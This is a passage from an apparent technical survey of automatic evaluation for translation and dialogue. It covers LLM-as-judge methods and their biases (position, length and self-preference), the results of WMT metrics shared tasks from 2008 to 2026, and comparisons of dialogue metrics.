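In a better test from the same experiment, experts revised the annotators' scores and averaged them to decide which of two translations was better. TransRubric agreed with 59.9% of these decisions. The ten annotators agreed with 54.7% on average, though three of them agreed more often than TransRubric did. The elaborate prompt may not have contributed much, because on WMT's 2026 data TransRubric averaged 0.832 over the system-level and segment-level measures, and another judge that used the same model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, averaged 0.830.

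### Averaging over possible scores

G-Eval, which Yang Liu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2023, reduces the number of ties. The prompt describes the task and one criterion, such as how engaging a reply is. The model first writes its own list of steps for judging that criterion. These steps then go into a prompt together with the conversation and the reply, and the model fills in a score. Instead of keeping only the most probable score, G-Eval weights every possible score *s* by its probability:

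$$G = \sum_{s} p(s)\, s$$

Suppose a judge scores two replies to "Do you want to watch a movie today?" from 1 to 3. The probabilities here are invented.

| Reply | *p*(1) | *p*(2) | *p*(3) | Most probable score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure, Avengers infinity war is out. | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2 | 2.20 |
| I didn't finish my assignment. | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 2 | 1.75 |

A judge that reports only its most probable score would give both replies a 2, but weighting each possible score by its probability puts the first reply ahead. OpenAI did not release GPT-4's token probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues had it score each text 20 times and used the share of runs that gave each score in place of its probability.

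G-Eval was tested on the Topical-Chat replies that Mehri and Eskenazi's researchers had rated for USR. Averaged over four qualities, its Spearman correlation with the ratings was 0.588, compared with 0.403 for USR and 0.417 for UniEval, a trained metric. Its lead over UniEval was much smaller by Pearson correlation, 0.575 to 0.552. G-Eval did about as well with the older and cheaper GPT-3.5 as with GPT-4, reaching a Spearman correlation of 0.585.

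### Choosing between two answers

A judge can also compare two answers directly, as raters do in ACUTE-Eval. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues tested this in 2023 with MT-Bench, a set of 80 chatbot questions, each with a follow-up. The judge receives a question and two answers, writes a short comparison, then chooses one answer or declares a tie.

On the opening questions, GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of cases, while the experts agreed with one another in 81%. The often-quoted 85% excludes all cases in which either side saw a tie or GPT-4 contradicted itself. With those cases included, the figures were 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random choice. As with other metrics, a judge that agrees with experts more often than they agree with each other is not necessarily better than either expert.

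### Position, length and self-preference

Zheng and colleagues also looked for systematic errors in these verdicts. A judge has position bias if its choice depends on which answer comes first. They tested for this by running each comparison twice, with the answers swapped the second time. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, while Claude-v1, an early model from Anthropic, did so only 24% of the time. The test was hard because each pair contained two similar answers from the same model. The usual remedy is to run both orders and count a win only if the verdicts agree. This doubles the number of judgments and turns many close comparisons into ties. A judge that scores one text at a time avoids position bias.

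Length bias is a judge's preference for longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing. For 23 answers that contained a numbered list, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the list and placed the reworded copy in front of the original. A judge failed if it rated the padded answer as better. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each failed 91% of the time, and GPT-4 failed 9% of the time. In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues corrected the judgments in AlpacaEval, another chatbot benchmark, for length after they were made. They fitted a regression that estimates which answer the judge would have chosen if both had been equally long. This raised the correlation between the benchmark's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98.

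Self-preference is harder to demonstrate because a judge's own answers may deserve the high ratings it gives them, so the test needs human ratings of the same texts. In Zheng and colleagues' data, GPT-4's own answers won about 10 percentage points more often when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were, and Claude-v1's won about 25 points more often when Claude-v1 was the judge. GPT-3.5 did not favour its own answers, and Zheng and colleagues thought the data too limited to settle the matter. Liu and colleagues found a related pattern when G-Eval scored news summaries by professional writers and by GPT-3.5. It gave GPT-3.5's summaries higher scores on average, even among pairs in which human judges had preferred the writer's version.

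Developers often try to reduce self-preference by choosing a judge from a different company than the systems it evaluates, or by combining several judges. LLM-as-a-Jury, a framework in the European Association for Machine Translation's *Proceedings of the 26th Annual Conference*, uses logistic regression to combine several models' verdicts on whether a translation is fit to publish. Combining judges helps only to the extent that they make different errors, so a jury whose members all favour fluent machine-written prose will favour it too.

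The easiest remedy is to instruct the model to ignore the candidates' labels, order and length. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) includes this instruction in its prompt for a pairwise judge. A developer would still have to swap the candidates to find out whether the model complies. The percentages from 2023 describe models that nobody would choose as a judge today, but the tests work on any model.

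### Smaller models that list errors and correct them

Translation companies often cannot send clients' documents to an outside provider for scoring. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues (2026) tested three open models with 9 to 30 billion parameters, which a company can run on its own hardware. They used a single prompt to ask for a score from 0 to 100, a list of errors with a severity and suggested correction for each, and a corrected version of the whole text. For each error, the model has to quote the relevant words from the source as well as the translation, because omitted content appears only in the source.

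A program then discards errors whose quoted words do not appear in the translation. If the model has listed one error under several severities, the program keeps only the most severe listing. For Czech–German, this filtering removed half of the 44,099 errors listed by the open model Qwen3, but only 7% of those from Google's larger Gemini 3 Flash.

The table shows soft pairwise accuracy for ranking systems on WMT 2025 data, averaged over Czech–German, English–Italian and English–Ukrainian. COMET-22 needs a reference, so its average excludes English–Italian.

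| Evaluator | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | judge | 0.87 |
| GEMBA v2 | judge | 0.84 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | judge, *CompactQE* prompt | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | judge, *CompactQE* prompt | 0.82 |
| COMET-22 | supervised metric | 0.73 |
| EuroLLM, 9 billion | judge, *CompactQE* prompt | 0.72 |
| MetricX-25, without reference | supervised metric | 0.71 |
| One annotator with the other | human | 0.71 |
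| CometKiwi-22 | supervised metric | 0.60 |

Guttmann and colleagues point out that all their judges agreed with people more closely than the two annotators agreed with each other. But the judges were compared with the average of both annotators' scores, which contains less random error than one annotator's scores alone.

On single translations, the open models did worse than both the large commercial models and the trained metrics, and they were also poor at locating errors. On the measure that counts both misses and false alarms, Gemma 3 scored at most 11% and Gemini 3 Flash at most 18%, compared with 30% to 37% for two human annotators. For English–Italian, Qwen3 marked a quarter of the text that people had marked, but before filtering only 3% of what it marked matched their annotations. These error lists would waste a translator's time, even though the same model ranks whole systems well.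 The suggested corrections might be more useful, but Guttmann and colleagues did not evaluate them.

A more elaborate design may do better. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) presents ORBIT, a family of judges that use one or several model calls per translation. According to the paper, the strongest version locates errors as well as human experts do, at about a twentieth of the cost.

### The same judges on three kinds of text

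Most tests of LLM judges cover a single task, often in English. In *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) used the same models to judge three kinds of text in many languages: translations, open-ended writing in ten languages (such as a news article about a new shopping centre), and summaries of product and restaurant reviews written mostly in languages other than the summary's. For the writing and the summaries, the judges received the same instructions as the human annotators and scored each quality separately from 1 to 7.

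The table shows how accurately judges rank systems and how accurately they rank single outputs for the same prompt. For single outputs, a judge that picked at random among "better", "worse" and "equal" would have an average accuracy of 0.33.

| Judge | Writing: systems | Writing: single | Summaries: systems | Summaries: single | Translation: systems | Translation: single |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
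| GPT-4.1 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Command A | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.29 |

Large models ranked systems well for all three kinds of text, but the smallest sometimes performed close to chance. No judge was good at evaluating single outputs. Llama 4 Maverick's score of 0.19 for translation is worse than random choice, which could happen if it gave most translations the same score while people scored them differently.

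GPT-4.1 had a similar problem with the summaries. For each quality, it gave perfect scores to almost all the outputs of four to nine systems, although human raters gave even the best system an average of only about 6 out of 7. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that the good system rankings reflect some other property of the texts. That is plausible, because a stronger model tends to write summaries that are both more natural and more faithful. A judge that scored only naturalness would then rank the systems correctly for faithfulness without checking any facts.

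Self-preference may also have affected these results. Each judge scored its own writing and summaries along with those of other systems, and the published averages do not separate the two sets of scores.

### Why did a judge rank human translation below machines?

*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) describes FACET, a judge that splits the work into three prompts for the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. One prompt is for finding errors of meaning and includes the source and the translation. Another is for finding errors of language and includes only the translation. The last covers the whole translated document and is for checking whether names and terms stay the same. Each error is assigned 1 to 4 points according to its severity, and the segment's score is the negative of the total points.

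In one Czech–German document, the consistency prompt detected that a workshop was translated as "brush factory" in the headline and "grinding shop" in the text. Both terms were wrong, since the workshop had made files, but the prompt for checking meaning detected neither error. Across the test set, the consistency check changed 10% of the segment scores but did not change the system ranking.

The entries included two kinds of human translation, one done from scratch and the other by correcting machine output (post-editing). FACET ranked the post-edited translations first or second in all six language pairs where they appeared, with a mean rank of 1.3. It ranked the translations from scratch between 8th and 20th in seven pairs, with a mean of 13.3, behind many machine systems. Only Czech–German and Czech–Vietnamese had both kinds, and in each the post-edited version ranked first and the one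 from scratch 15th.

Kim and colleagues offered two explanations. Post-edited text may be more polished, or the judge may penalise the freer wording of someone translating from scratch but not wording that stays close to the source, as post-edited text does. WMT's references that year, which were also post-edited or machine-made, cannot explain the result because FACET uses no references. Kim and colleagues could not decide between the two explanations without human ratings, which WMT had not yet released.

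*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) later analysed those ratings for 16 language pairs and 44 entries. It computed the ranks both by averaging over segments and by averaging within each document first, because the first method gives long documents more weight.

| | From scratch | Post-edited |
|---|---|---|
| FACET, mean rank | 13.3 | 1.3 |
| Human raters, rank by segments | 1 | 8 |
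| Human raters, rank by documents | 1 | 2 |
| Errors marked by people, per segment | 1.22 | 0.81 |
| Major errors among them | 0.30 | 0.36 |

The raters put translation from scratch first either way, so FACET's low rank for it does not reflect their judgments. Their ratings do not clearly support the reverse order either. The ranks are rough because different entries had ratings for different segments, and the human translations covered only six of the 16 pairs. Kanojia and colleagues also entered a set of their own machine translations, which allows a fairer comparison on shared segments. Translation from scratch beat that set by 5.7 points out of 100 and post-editing by 5.8.

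FACET's scoring rule may account for part of the gap. Annotators marked more errors in the translations from scratch than in the post-edited ones, but fewer major errors. FACET deducts 1 or 2 points for a minor error and 3 or 4 for a major one. At the midpoints of 1.5 and 3.5, the translations from scratch would lose 2.4 points per segment for the errors the annotators marked, and the post-edited ones would lose 1.9. The post-edited text would therefore score higher under this rule even without any bias toward source-like wording.

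The same rule does not explain why so many machine systems ranked above human translation from scratch. Kanojia and colleagues' machine translations ranked 13th by segments, and the errors people marked in them would lower their score by 3.5 points. FACET therefore probably found faults in the human translations that annotators did not, or missed many in the machine output. A preference for wording close to the source could cause both. Researchers could test this by having the judge score two translations of the same text, one literal and one free, that professionals had rated equally good.

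The raters' preference may depend on the protocol. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses RATE, a more detailed protocol that scores accuracy and fluency separately, and finds that machine translations now surpass the human reference in accuracy.

FACET ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 above Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with mean ranks of 4.6 and 10.5, but human raters preferred Gemini. The human preference was two to three points, estimated from Kanojia and colleagues' comparisons with their own entry. FACET is built on an OpenAI model, so a bias towards the style of that model family could explain the disagreement, but two systems are too few to establish that.

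## What the WMT shared tasks found about translation metrics

Kim and colleagues had no human ratings to check FACET's scores against, so they could not explain why it scored post-edited translations higher. Developers who enter a metric at WMT also have to score translations without yet knowing how people rated them, so the results are harder to tune for than those they report on old data. WMT has run this kind of test every year since 2008.

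### How a round works

Each round takes its material from a translation contest. Teams translate a new test set, the organisers add translations from public language models and commercial services, and people rate a sample of the output. Metric developers receive the sources, the translations and any references, and return a score for each translation. The organisers then compute how well each metric's scores agree with the human ratings. They also run familiar metrics such as BLEU, chrF and COMET-22 as baselines, so readers can follow a metric from year to year.

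In 2026, WMT released the test set on 23 July and closed submissions on 2 August, about a month before it expected the human ratings to be complete. Until then, a public leaderboard showed only how well each entry agreed with scores from simple automatic metrics, which WMT provided so that teams could check their files.

Developers can practise on ratings from earlier years, but none existed for English–Northern Sámi. Garland and Berger, who don't speak Northern Sámi, therefore made a practice set from 2,000 segments. They left half unchanged and damaged the other half with random punctuation errors, missing or extra words and pieces of the English source. They then tested which judges could tell the halves apart, though they admitted this was no real substitute for human ratings.

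WMT groups the metrics into ranks. For each pair of metrics, it tests whether the difference in their agreement with human judgments could be due to chance. The best metric gets rank 1, as does each metric below it until one is significantly worse than a metric already in the group. That metric starts rank 2, and so on. Two metrics that are not significantly different may still end up in different ranks, so a difference of one rank means little.

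The ratings have changed more than this routine. WMT's data for developing metrics consists of relative rankings for 2008 to 2015, DA scores for 2016 to 2022, MQM scores for 2020 to 2024 and ESA scores for 2025. The formula for agreement has also changed several times. An agreement of 0.80 in one year may therefore be worse than 0.75 in another, and only scores from the same year can be safely compared.

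### When BLEU was hard to beat

For about ten years, developers had no compelling reason to switch from BLEU to another metric. BLEU's agreement with human ratings varied widely from year to year, but trained metrics could do little better as long as they only reweighted counts of matching words.

WMT's method of measuring agreement with human judgments also overstated how well BLEU performed. Mathur and colleagues showed that two very weak systems in the 2019 English–German task made BLEU look almost as good as the supervised metric ESIM.

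Trained metrics began to outperform chrF and BLEU once they could learn from sentence vectors instead of word counts. In 2018, RUSE beat both at scoring individual translations into English. COMET-RANK was tested in 2020 on the previous year's data, and for translations from English its correlation with human ratings was 0.14 higher than chrF's. Freitag and colleagues then questioned the reliability of WMT's human ratings, and in 2021 the organisers of the metrics task began to collect MQM ratings from professional translators.

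### Trained metrics in the lead, 2021 to 2024

MQM is expensive, so the main results for these four years come from only three language pairs a year. In 2021 and 2022, these were English–German, English–Russian and Chinese–English. The 2022 test covered news, social media, online shopping and customer service chats, and the trained metrics did well on all four. *Stop Using BLEU*, by Markus Freitag and colleagues, reports that year's results.

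The table shows results from the three years after the switch. Each row uses a different measure, so the numbers are comparable only within a row. The GPT-4 result for 2022 comes from a test that Kocmi and Federmann ran after the contest.

| Year and measure | LLM judge | Trained metric | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, pairwise accuracy for systems | GEMBA with GPT-4, 0.898 | MetricX, 0.850 | 0.734 | 0.708 |
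| 2023, average of accuracies and correlations | GEMBA-MQM, 0.802 | xCOMET ensemble, 0.825 | 0.694 | 0.696 |
| 2024, average of system and segment accuracy | GEMBA-ESA, 0.711 | MetricX-24, 0.721 | 0.608 | 0.589 |

In both 2023 and 2024, trained metrics ranked slightly ahead of LLM judges and far ahead of BLEU and chrF. In 2023, the organisers also warned that poor references could make a good metric look bad.

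The 2024 round tested whether trained metrics would still work when large language models did the translating. Kulesza and Shieber had predicted 20 years earlier that a metric trained on ratings would go out of date as systems made different errors. That had not happened by 2024. The fine-tuned metrics still ranked highest, even though two of the three language pairs, English–Spanish and Japanese–Chinese, were new to WMT's MQM data. But all the languages in these contests have large amounts of text for a model to learn from.

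### 2025: more languages and harder texts

In the much broader 2025 round, Lavie and colleagues tested metrics on 16 language pairs, including English into Bhojpuri, Maasai and Egyptian Arabic. The texts were short stories, news, social media posts and video transcripts, chosen because a program predicted they would be difficult to translate. Each segment was closer in length to a paragraph than to a sentence. About 20 systems translated the texts for each language pair, and professional translators wrote references from scratch for 14 pairs.

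For 14 language pairs, two people gave each translation an ESA rating. Japanese–Chinese and English–Korean had MQM ratings instead. To save effort, the raters saw only the half of the source segments whose translations differed most between systems, as measured by chrF.

The 48 automatic evaluators included nine baselines, 27 entries from participating teams, and 12 general-purpose language models that the organisers gave a simple scoring prompt. The table shows average results for some of them over the 14 pairs with references, using soft pairwise accuracy for systems and tie-calibrated accuracy for single translations. TASER-Ref prompts OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to judge translations and gives it the reference.

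| Evaluator | Type | Systems | Single translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | judge | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | judge | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA v2 | judge | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | unsupervised | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | string matching | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | unsupervised | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| BLEU | string matching | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25, with reference | supervised | 0.727 | 0.539 |
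| COMET-22 | supervised | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Translation-only sentinel | control | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| CometKiwi-22 | supervised, reference-free | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Source-only sentinel | control | 0.509 | 0.193 |

LLM judges were the best at ranking systems. At scoring single translations, YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore took the first three places, and even BLEU ranked above COMET-22 and MetricX-25. CometKiwi-22, one of the best reference-free metrics of 2022, did worse at both than a sentinel metric that never sees the source.

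The segment-level ranking surprised the organisers most, although the differences there are small. YiSi-1 ranked about two more pairs of translations correctly per hundred than COMET-22. The setback for trained metrics was larger at the system level, where YiSi-1 led by about eight in a hundred.

The remaining two pairs, English–Italian and English–Maasai, had no reference translations, so BLEU, chrF, YiSi-1 and BERTScore could not be used. GEMBA v2 had the highest score for systems at 0.764, well ahead of MetricX-25 at 0.583. On single translations, the two were nearly equal, at 0.512 and 0.514.

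### Why the trained metrics fell behind

Lavie and colleagues could not fully explain the result. They pointed to the harder texts, the longer and therefore fewer segments, and the wider range of languages and translation quality. They also checked some more specific explanations.

The new system-level measure, soft pairwise accuracy, did not cause chrF's lead over COMET-22. Under the older pairwise accuracy, COMET-22's score changed by less than 0.01 and chrF stayed far ahead.

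The choice of translation systems mattered much more. Some teams had tuned their systems to score well on metrics such as COMET, which can raise the score without improving the translation. Lavie and colleagues repeated the system-level test using mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services, which were unlikely to have been tuned this way. COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770 while chrF barely changed, from 0.789 to 0.786, so the gap between them shrank by four fifths. The organisers did not repeat the test for single translations, so this result cannot explain how the metrics ranked on those.

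The metrics that rely most on references also did better where the references were good. Where the reference was poor, system-level agreement was about 0.15 lower for chrF, YiSi-1 and BERTScore, but only 0.04 lower for COMET-22. Agreement was 0.16 to 0.20 higher there for several small LLM judges, which saw no reference. This comparison covers only five language pairs with good references and three with poor ones, so the languages may account for some of the difference.

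A lack of ratings in the new languages is another plausible cause, since trained metrics tend to do worse on languages and subjects missing from their training data. But it may not be a sufficient explanation, because in the Microsoft comparison in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, COMET did well in many languages for which its training data had no ratings. That comparison used single sentences and older systems, however.

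The way WMT chose segments for rating may also have favoured chrF and BLEU. Raters saw the segments whose translations differed most in wording, which is what these metrics measure. Rating a random sample of the remaining segments would show whether the selection affected the results.

Kanojia and colleagues later tested larger trained metrics, without reference translations, on 25,824 of the 2025 translations in seven language pairs. When comparing two translations of the same text, MetricX-24 gave the higher score to the one people preferred 58.3% of the time, CometKiwi-XL 56.6% and xCOMET-XL 55.9%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Among the translations people rated best for each source, CometKiwi's correlation with the ratings was only 0.07. The weak results of 2025 were therefore not limited to older, smaller models or to WMT's official measures.

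### Why LLM judges did poorly on single translations

Claude 4 ranked whole systems almost as well as any evaluator but scored only 0.352 on single translations. Ties probably explain much of this gap. The source-only sentinel gets credit only for ties, so its accuracy equals the share of pairs that the human raters tied. That share was about 19%, compared with 53% in the English–German MQM data from 2022. The raters used a slider from 0 to 100, which left them plenty of room to give two translations different scores.

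A metric that never predicted a tie and guessed the order of every pair would therefore be right on about half of the other 81%, for an accuracy of 0.40. Claude 4 did worse than guessing. It ranked the systems too well to have misjudged quality that badly, so it must have given many translations equal scores. Tie calibration cannot correct this, because it can only turn small score differences into ties.

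GEMBA v2 supports this explanation. It runs GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller model than GPT-4.1, ten times per translation, which gives finer scores. Its accuracy on single translations was 0.533, compared with 0.489 for GPT-4.1. The two prompts also differ, so finer scores may not account for the whole gain. Still, developers comparing single translations should probably not rely on one whole-number score from a judge.

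Ties cannot explain why YiSi-1 and chrF beat COMET-22, since all three give finely graded scores.

### Marking errors, and the second rater

In another part of the 2025 task, programs had to mark each error in a translation and classify it as major or minor. WMT compared their marks with those of human annotators, character by character. Precision is the share of the program's marked characters that the annotator also marked, and recall is the share of the annotator's marked characters that the program also marked. The F1 score combines precision and recall, with half credit for characters where the program and the annotator disagree about severity.

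Suppose an annotator marks "Spanish" as a major error in "I don't speak Spanish!", and a program marks "speak Spanish". The program has marked 13 characters, including the space, and the annotator 7, all of which overlap. The score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 7}{13 + 7} = 0.70$$

If the program had called the error minor, the overlap would count as 3.5 characters and the score would be 0.35.

The table shows average results as percentages. The first three columns pool all the characters in a language pair, so long segments with many errors count most. The last column averages the scores of individual translations. AIP prompts OpenAI's reasoning models, and AutoLQA is a fine-tuned OpenAI model from the translation company Phrase. The second rater's figures cover only the 14 ESA pairs.

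| | Precision | Recall | F1, pooled | F1, per translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GemSpanEval | 28 | 11 | 13 | 14 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 21 | 13 | 13 | 16 |
| AIP | 10 | 20 | 12 | 30 |
| AutoLQA | 16 | 10 | 9 | 16 |
| Second rater | 47 | 48 | 47 | 72 |

No program came close to the second rater. The programs' ranking depends on how the scores are averaged. GemSpanEval won on the official pooled measure, but AIP scored about twice as high as GemSpanEval when every translation counted equally. AIP had the lowest pooled precision, even though its developers had told the model to mark only errors it was confident about.

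The averages also hide how much agreement between the two raters varied by language. It was 93% for English–Maasai, where annotators often marked an entire segment as wrong, but only 12% for English–Japanese and English–Chinese. AIP scored 10% and 9% on those two pairs, almost as high as the second rater, so its low scores there may be due more to the difficulty of the task than to AIP itself. For English–Ukrainian, the second rater reached 37% and no program exceeded 9%, so the programs missed errors that people could agree on.

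LLM judges came closer to the second rater at recognising complete failures. For English–Serbian, GPT-4.1 scored 74% and Claude 4 73%, compared with 86% for the second rater, 42% for COMET-22 and 17% for chrF. A metric can therefore rank ordinary translations well but still be poor at detecting the worst ones.

The second set of ratings arrived too late for a full analysis, so the main rankings of metrics use only the first. Averaging the two sets would have reduced the random error.

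### How large a score difference matters

Lavie and colleagues also estimated how far apart two systems' scores must be for human ratings to have an 80% chance of showing a significant difference. The table gives this threshold over all 14 pairs with references.

| Metric | Score difference |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 3.0 |
| chrF | 2.8 |
| COMET-22 | 0.017 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.0078 |
| TASER-Ref | 4.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.1 |

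A BLEU difference of only 0.87 has an 80% chance of passing a statistical test on the BLEU scores. A developer who gains one point can therefore often report a significant improvement that people would not notice. The test shows that the gain in BLEU is unlikely to be due to the choice of test sentences, not that the translations are better. Lavie and colleagues warn against using these thresholds in place of significance tests or human evaluation.

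### 2026: new ratings and machine-made references

In 2026, WMT expanded the test to 21 language pairs, adopted contrastive ESA, and stopped commissioning references translated from scratch. The references were instead machine translations, some corrected by people and the rest selected by a program.

Kanojia and colleagues produced machine-translated references for ten language pairs that had no human ones. They had seven models translate the texts, then used a trained metric to choose the best version of each document. Raters later scored some of these reference sets as high as the strongest systems, but in other language pairs the references scored up to 17 points lower on a 100-point scale. A metric that compares output with such a reference may penalise a system for translating better than the reference.

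The official 2026 results paper is again by Alon Lavie and colleagues. Its subtitle is *Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators*, according to Machine Translate's *WMT26*, a copy of the conference programme. That fits the 2025 results, in which Guttmann and colleagues' open models ranked systems well. But those models did worse on single translations, and the subtitle does not specify whether compact models were competitive in 2026 at ranking systems, judging single translations, or both.

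*Hy-MT3* reproduces some of the official results for eight language pairs that WMT had asked every team to cover, including Czech–German, Chinese–Japanese and English–Northern Sámi. WMT again used soft pairwise accuracy to compare systems, but for single translations it replaced tie-calibrated accuracy with a correlation between score differences.

| Evaluator | Type | Systems | Single translations | Average |
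|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | judge | 0.924 | 0.736 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | judge | 0.920 | 0.735 | 0.828 |
| bytepop_pro10 | combination of models | 0.918 | 0.733 | 0.826 |
| chrF | string matching | 0.890 | 0.601 | 0.746 |
| COMET-22 | supervised | 0.862 | 0.610 | 0.736 |
| spBLEU | string matching | 0.885 | 0.566 | 0.725 |
| gemba-poly, with Llama 3.3 | judge | 0.884 | 0.510 | 0.697 |
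| xCOMET-XXL | supervised | 0.822 | 0.540 | 0.681 |
| BERTScore | unsupervised | 0.858 | 0.496 | 0.677 |
| CometKiwi-22 | supervised, reference-free | 0.724 | 0.426 | 0.575 |

Unlike in 2025, the best judges led clearly on single translations as well as systems. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which used no reference, came first among the official entries, though its lead over chrF on systems was only 0.034. WMT had listed Gemini as a planned baseline, so no participating team appears to have beaten a model that was already publicly available.

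These rows do not test the claim about compact models. The only open-weight LLM judge among them, gemba-poly, uses a Llama 3.3 model with 70 billion parameters, and it scored below chrF. Tencent chose which rows to include in *Hy-MT3*, which presents the company's own models and judge, and left out YiSi-1 and the newest versions of MetricX.

WMT also added a task closer to what a translation company needs, which is to decide whether a segment is free of errors and can be published without a human check. Plain accuracy would be misleading here. If 80 of 100 translations were free of errors, a program that approved everything would be right 80% of the time. WMT therefore uses the Matthews correlation coefficient. If *TP* and *TN* are the good and bad translations classified correctly, *FP* the bad ones approved and *FN* the good ones held back, then

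$$MCC = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

A program that approved 70 of the 80 good translations and 5 of the 20 bad ones would score 0.58. One that approved everything would score 0, because the numerator would be zero. The coefficient treats both kinds of mistake alike, but for a company, publishing a bad translation of a contract may be far worse than checking a good one unnecessarily.

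### What held from year to year

The most stable result is that strong LLM judges rank translation systems well. GPT-4 did so on the 2022 data, GPT-4.1 in 2025 and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 2026. These tests used three kinds of human ratings and two measures of agreement, and covered both sentences and paragraphs, so the result probably doesn't depend on any one of those choices. The choice of model does matter, since Mistral 7B scored only 0.527 at ranking systems in 2025, not far above the source-only sentinel.

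It is less clear how well judges compare single translations. They did better in 2026 than in 2025, but between those years WMT changed the measure, the rating protocol and the languages, and developers moved to newer models. The new measure doesn't require judges to predict ties exactly, so it probably helped those that give many equal scores. The 2025 translations, ratings and metric scores are public, and recalculating the 2025 results with the 2026 measure would show how much of the improvement came from the new measure.

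Trained metrics consistently outperformed BLEU and chrF from 2021 to 2024, but they were tested on only three language pairs a year, with one rating protocol. In 2025, chrF beat COMET-22 at both levels, and in 2026 the two were nearly tied on average. Neither metric had changed, so the difference must come from the test. The 2025 comparison without tuned systems suggests that much of the difference came from which translation systems were included. Developers comparing ordinary systems in well-resourced languages still have good reason to prefer a trained metric to BLEU, but they have less reason to expect the same advantage in Bhojpuri or with a system trained to raise its COMET score.

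BERTScore ranked third on single translations in 2025, but in 2026 it fell well behind both chrF and COMET-22. The poorer references may explain the drop, although chrF depends on them too.

CometKiwi-22 declined the most. It was trained on the same ratings as COMET-22 but fell below the translation-only sentinel in 2025 and came last in the 2026 table. The main difference is that COMET-22 also uses a reference, which seems to have protected it as the texts and systems changed. Large judges no longer seem to need a reference, since the two best in 2026 worked without one.

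## What the dialogue evaluation challenges found

Dialogue researchers had no yearly metric comparison like WMT's, and developers often tested a new metric only on ratings they had collected themselves. In *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics*, Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri (2021) ran 23 metrics on the same ten datasets of rated conversations. They named four metrics, including USR, as the most dependable for single replies, but even these did well on some datasets and badly on others.

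### How the ranking changed with the data

The table gives Spearman correlations with human ratings on six of the datasets. A dash means the metric could not score the dataset. GRADE, DEB, DynaEval and FlowScore date from 2020 or 2021. GRADE models how the topic shifts from one message to the next. DEB was trained on irrelevant replies that people wrote to be hard to detect. DynaEval and FlowScore were designed for longer conversations.

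| Metric | Topical-Chat, replies | DailyDialog, replies | Twitter, replies | FED, replies | FED, conversations | DSTC9, conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.32 | – | – | – |
| USR | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| GRADE | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.12 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| DEB | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| DynaEval | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
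| FlowScore | 0.08 | – | 0.10 | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

USR ranked first on Topical-Chat, where its developers had trained and tested it, but 13th on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. METEOR, the word-matching metric from 2005, fell from second to 17th, while DEB rose from 15th to first. Most metrics did best on the data their developers had originally used. This is partly because metrics were trained on that data, but developers also choose a metric's design and settings to suit the data they are using.

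The metrics' performance also depended on which chatbots wrote the replies. Simple systems wrote the replies in the Topical-Chat and Twitter datasets. Their bad replies often consist of irrelevant words, which a word-matching metric can detect. Stronger systems wrote the DailyDialog replies, and the bad ones are harder to recognise by their words.

Subject matter can't be the main cause, because three of the ten datasets take their conversations from DailyDialog, and USR's correlation on them was 0.06, 0.64 and 0.65. In the two datasets where the correlation was high, the replies answered a single message and came from simpler systems. One of the two also included replies by people, and the other asked raters only about coherence. A wide range of quality also raises a correlation, as outliers did at WMT.

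Conversation length also affected how well the metrics worked. The preceding conversation averages two messages in the DailyDialog dataset above, 12 in FED and 27 in DSTC9. Many metrics built on BERT got worse as conversations got longer, while those built on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, tended to improve.

As in translation, a metric could rank systems well and still score single items poorly. FlowScore's correlation with human ratings was only 0.14 for single DSTC9 conversations but 0.90 for ranking the 20 systems. System-level results for two other datasets are uninformative because each dataset had only two chatbots, so every metric's correlation was either 1 or −1.

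Yeh and colleagues also averaged the scores of all their metrics. On two of the six datasets with references, this average beat every individual metric. On DailyDialog it reached only 0.15, compared with 0.36 for DEB.

### Three contests

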